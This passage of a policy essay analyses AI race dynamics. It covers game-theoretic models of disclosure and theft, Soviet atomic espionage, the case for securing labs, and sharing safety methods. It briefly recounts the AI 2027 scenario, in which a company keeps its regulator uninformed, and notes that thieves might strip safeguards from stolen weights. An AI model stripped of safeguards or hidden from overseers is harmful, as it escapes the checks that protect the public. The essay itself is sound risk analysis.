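Teams that know neither their own capability nor the other team's choose full safety, because cutting corners would bring them no net gain. A team that knows only its own capability is more careful the stronger it is, since it expects to win anyway. When both capabilities are known, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be, because with any more care the other team could win by abandoning safety altogether. Full knowledge is therefore very dangerous in a close race, though harmless in an uneven one.

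The leader's safety is generally its lead divided by enmity, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. In the close race, halving enmity would cut the risk from 70% to 40%. When enmity is low and cutting corners gives a big advantage, full knowledge can even be safer than private knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model, but the example suggests what it might do. Suppose the weaker team raises its capability from 0.3 to 1.2 by stealing the leader's methods. If both teams always know each other's capability, the risk rises from zero to 70%. If neither knows the other's capability and the leader never suspects a theft, the leader stays as careful as before and the risk remains 25%. In this model, theft raises the risk when the leader learns that it has lost its lead, which is also when the race in *AI 2027* turns hostile.

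These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Capabilities are fixed, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and no team can attack another or negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. Companies now know far more about their own progress and cannot return to that safer ignorance.

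### When disclosure helps and when it harms

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, a higher score only makes winning more likely:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, a state has a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 10. Decisiveness is low in early research, when luck counts for a lot, and high when everyone knows what to build and the main question is who gets there first.

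In this model, disclosure leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, and states that discover they are close to cut corners. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition and disclosure raises the risk, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When decisiveness is lower, luck plays a larger part, so a small sacrifice of safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, and disclosure makes the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with an enmity of 0.9, in which disclosure goes from reducing the risk to raising it at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.3 gives a state an 86% chance of winning.

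They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state then bears less of the risk its own recklessness creates. Stolen weights could create this situation. The owner and the thief would run the same powerful model, and the thief might have removed its safeguards.

Cold War history shows that secrecy can either speed up a race or keep one from starting. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans could not check this, believed they were behind and built quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would have given them much less reason to hurry. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, gave the Americans accurate information and started a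 race. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases' fit is weak evidence for it. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have built nuclear weapons of their own.

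AI companies often overtake each other, which suggests that decisiveness has been fairly low so far. Decisiveness would rise if AI systems automated research and small leads began to compound, as they do in *AI 2027*. Disclosure could then become dangerous at the same time as governments most want to know how advanced their rivals are.

A wide gap is not always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may see recklessness as its only chance. Theft could in principle make such a race safer by giving the laggard a chance that doesn't depend on recklessness. However, theft tends to increase enmity, which raises the risk in all of these models.

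### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from spies in the Manhattan Project. The two most important were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who acted mainly out of political conviction. The documents covered methods for enriching uranium, plans for production plants and the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviets received this design from two spies, which made them more confident that it was genuine. They copied it for their first test in August 1949, four years after the first American one.

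The design was particularly useful to the Soviets because the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The poorer Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but extracting enough bomb-grade uranium from it for a simpler weapon would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen know-how thus weakened a control on materials, and stolen algorithmic insights could similarly weaken controls on AI chips.

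Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet programme, estimates two to three years. Michael Gordin thinks it may have been less, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted everything they received, though he accepts that the stolen material removed much uncertainty. Holloway is probably closer to the truth, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but his figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

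Even with stolen documents, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and processing plants to produce plutonium, and train thousands of engineers. Some of the training material came from the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the United States published days after bombing Hiroshima. The report left out important details, some of which the spies supplied.

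A small gain in time can still have large effects. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Espionage also damaged trust. The exposure of the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a spy in 1946 may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

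The closest AI parallel to atomic espionage is the theft of insights or code, which still leaves the thief needing chips and engineers. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb that the thief can copy, so the atomic case may understate what a rival would gain from them.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for strict security in June 2024. He argued that American companies were practically handing China the methods for building AI as capable as humans. He thought protecting these methods was even more urgent than protecting weights, because researchers were already making the key breakthroughs. Like RAND's researchers, he estimated that better algorithms make computing about three times as effective each year, so two years of secrets would give as much advantage as a tenfold increase in computing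 power.

He called for isolated data centres for both training and inference, intensive vetting of staff and constant monitoring, all with government help. He accepted that this might slow research by 10%, but thought the United States would be better off with 90% of its speed and a lead it could keep. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a company one or two years ahead could spend six months making a dangerous system safe, while a company one or two months ahead could not.

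Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that secrecy can produce a long lead, but later evidence is against this. He expected open models to fade as American companies stopped publishing. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a review of his forecasts, counts this as their clearest miss. Open models still trail the best closed ones by only months, and their developers have many ways to catch up without spying. If rivals would soon discover most secrets for themselves, guarding all of them could lose the leader more time than it gains.

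The case is much stronger for the weights of a model that can automate research, which a thief could use at once, and for the few insights that nobody can detect from outside.

### Whether a secure leader would be careful

Both Aschenbrenner's argument and the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a leader who does not have to fear theft has more room to be cautious. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model only when it has a clear lead follows the same logic.

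A company with a lead can afford to slow down, but it can also use the lead to win customers or get further ahead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads throughout and keeps racing because the government fears losing to China. A real company would also have domestic competitors, which might be closer behind than any foreign one. Better security gives the leader the option of slowing down, but the company would probably take that option only if regulation or an agreement required it.

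The leader must also know it is ahead. If every company hid its progress perfectly, a cautious leader would have to assume another company was level with it. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A spy who reported the state of the German programme could have made that race less urgent.

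Hiding techniques protects a developer's lead, but hiding capabilities is a different policy that may prevent anyone from knowing that the lead exists.

### Fear, hidden dangers and concentrated power

Critics of secrecy argue that countries tend to fear the worst when they don't know what their rivals are doing. According to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, precautions that seem reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other. An isolated data centre under military guard, for example, might be a defence against theft or the start of a secret weapons programme.

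Secrecy can also hide dangers from people who might address them. In *AI 2027*, only a small group knows what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defines deployment as external release, so the institute hears nothing. Some of the employees most likely to raise concerns have lost their access or their jobs.

The Manhattan Project shows how security can serve purposes other than stopping spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut it off. Security kept most American politicians from learning about the project, but it didn't stop Soviet spies from sending its designs to Moscow. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, observes that secrecy rules also tend to perpetuate themselves.

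If a company kept a very capable model secret, a few executives and officials would control it. They could use it to gain an advantage over competitors, voters or the legislature before anyone else understood what it could do.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that none of this requires publishing techniques, let alone weights. A company could let outside evaluators test its models and report their findings to the government. A company that discloses too little can disclose more later, but it cannot take back stolen weights. This is largely right, although outside testing works only if the company gives evaluators its strongest models and cannot suppress their results.

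Disclosing capabilities is also risky, because two rivals who learn they are level may both hurry. It is better to start by sharing reports of accidents and failed safety tests, which warn everyone about a shared danger and usually reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

### Sharing safety methods

Another proposal is for developers to share methods for making AI safe while keeping other techniques secret. Nobody knows who will win a race, and a disaster would harm everyone, so even a selfish company has reason to want its rivals to know how to avoid one.

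*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a broader exchange in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which most countries agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. In the paper's model, such a pact can be self-enforcing, meaning neither side gains by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind may prefer to race, and a leader far ahead may see little reason to share.

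Theft makes this kind of pact harder to reach. It can narrow the gap until the country that is behind prefers to race, and a country that can steal the leader's discoveries has less reason to promise anything in exchange for them.

It can also be hard to share safety methods without sharing capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research, but it made language models far more useful. A company might also use a safety method to move faster. If better monitoring halved the risk of releasing a model, the company might release a more powerful one sooner.

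Tests for dangerous abilities and methods for protecting weights are easier to share because they do little to make a model more capable, and because even hostile governments have a common interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists. Helping a rival protect its weights would make spying on it harder, but would also leave third parties with fewer poorly guarded models to steal.
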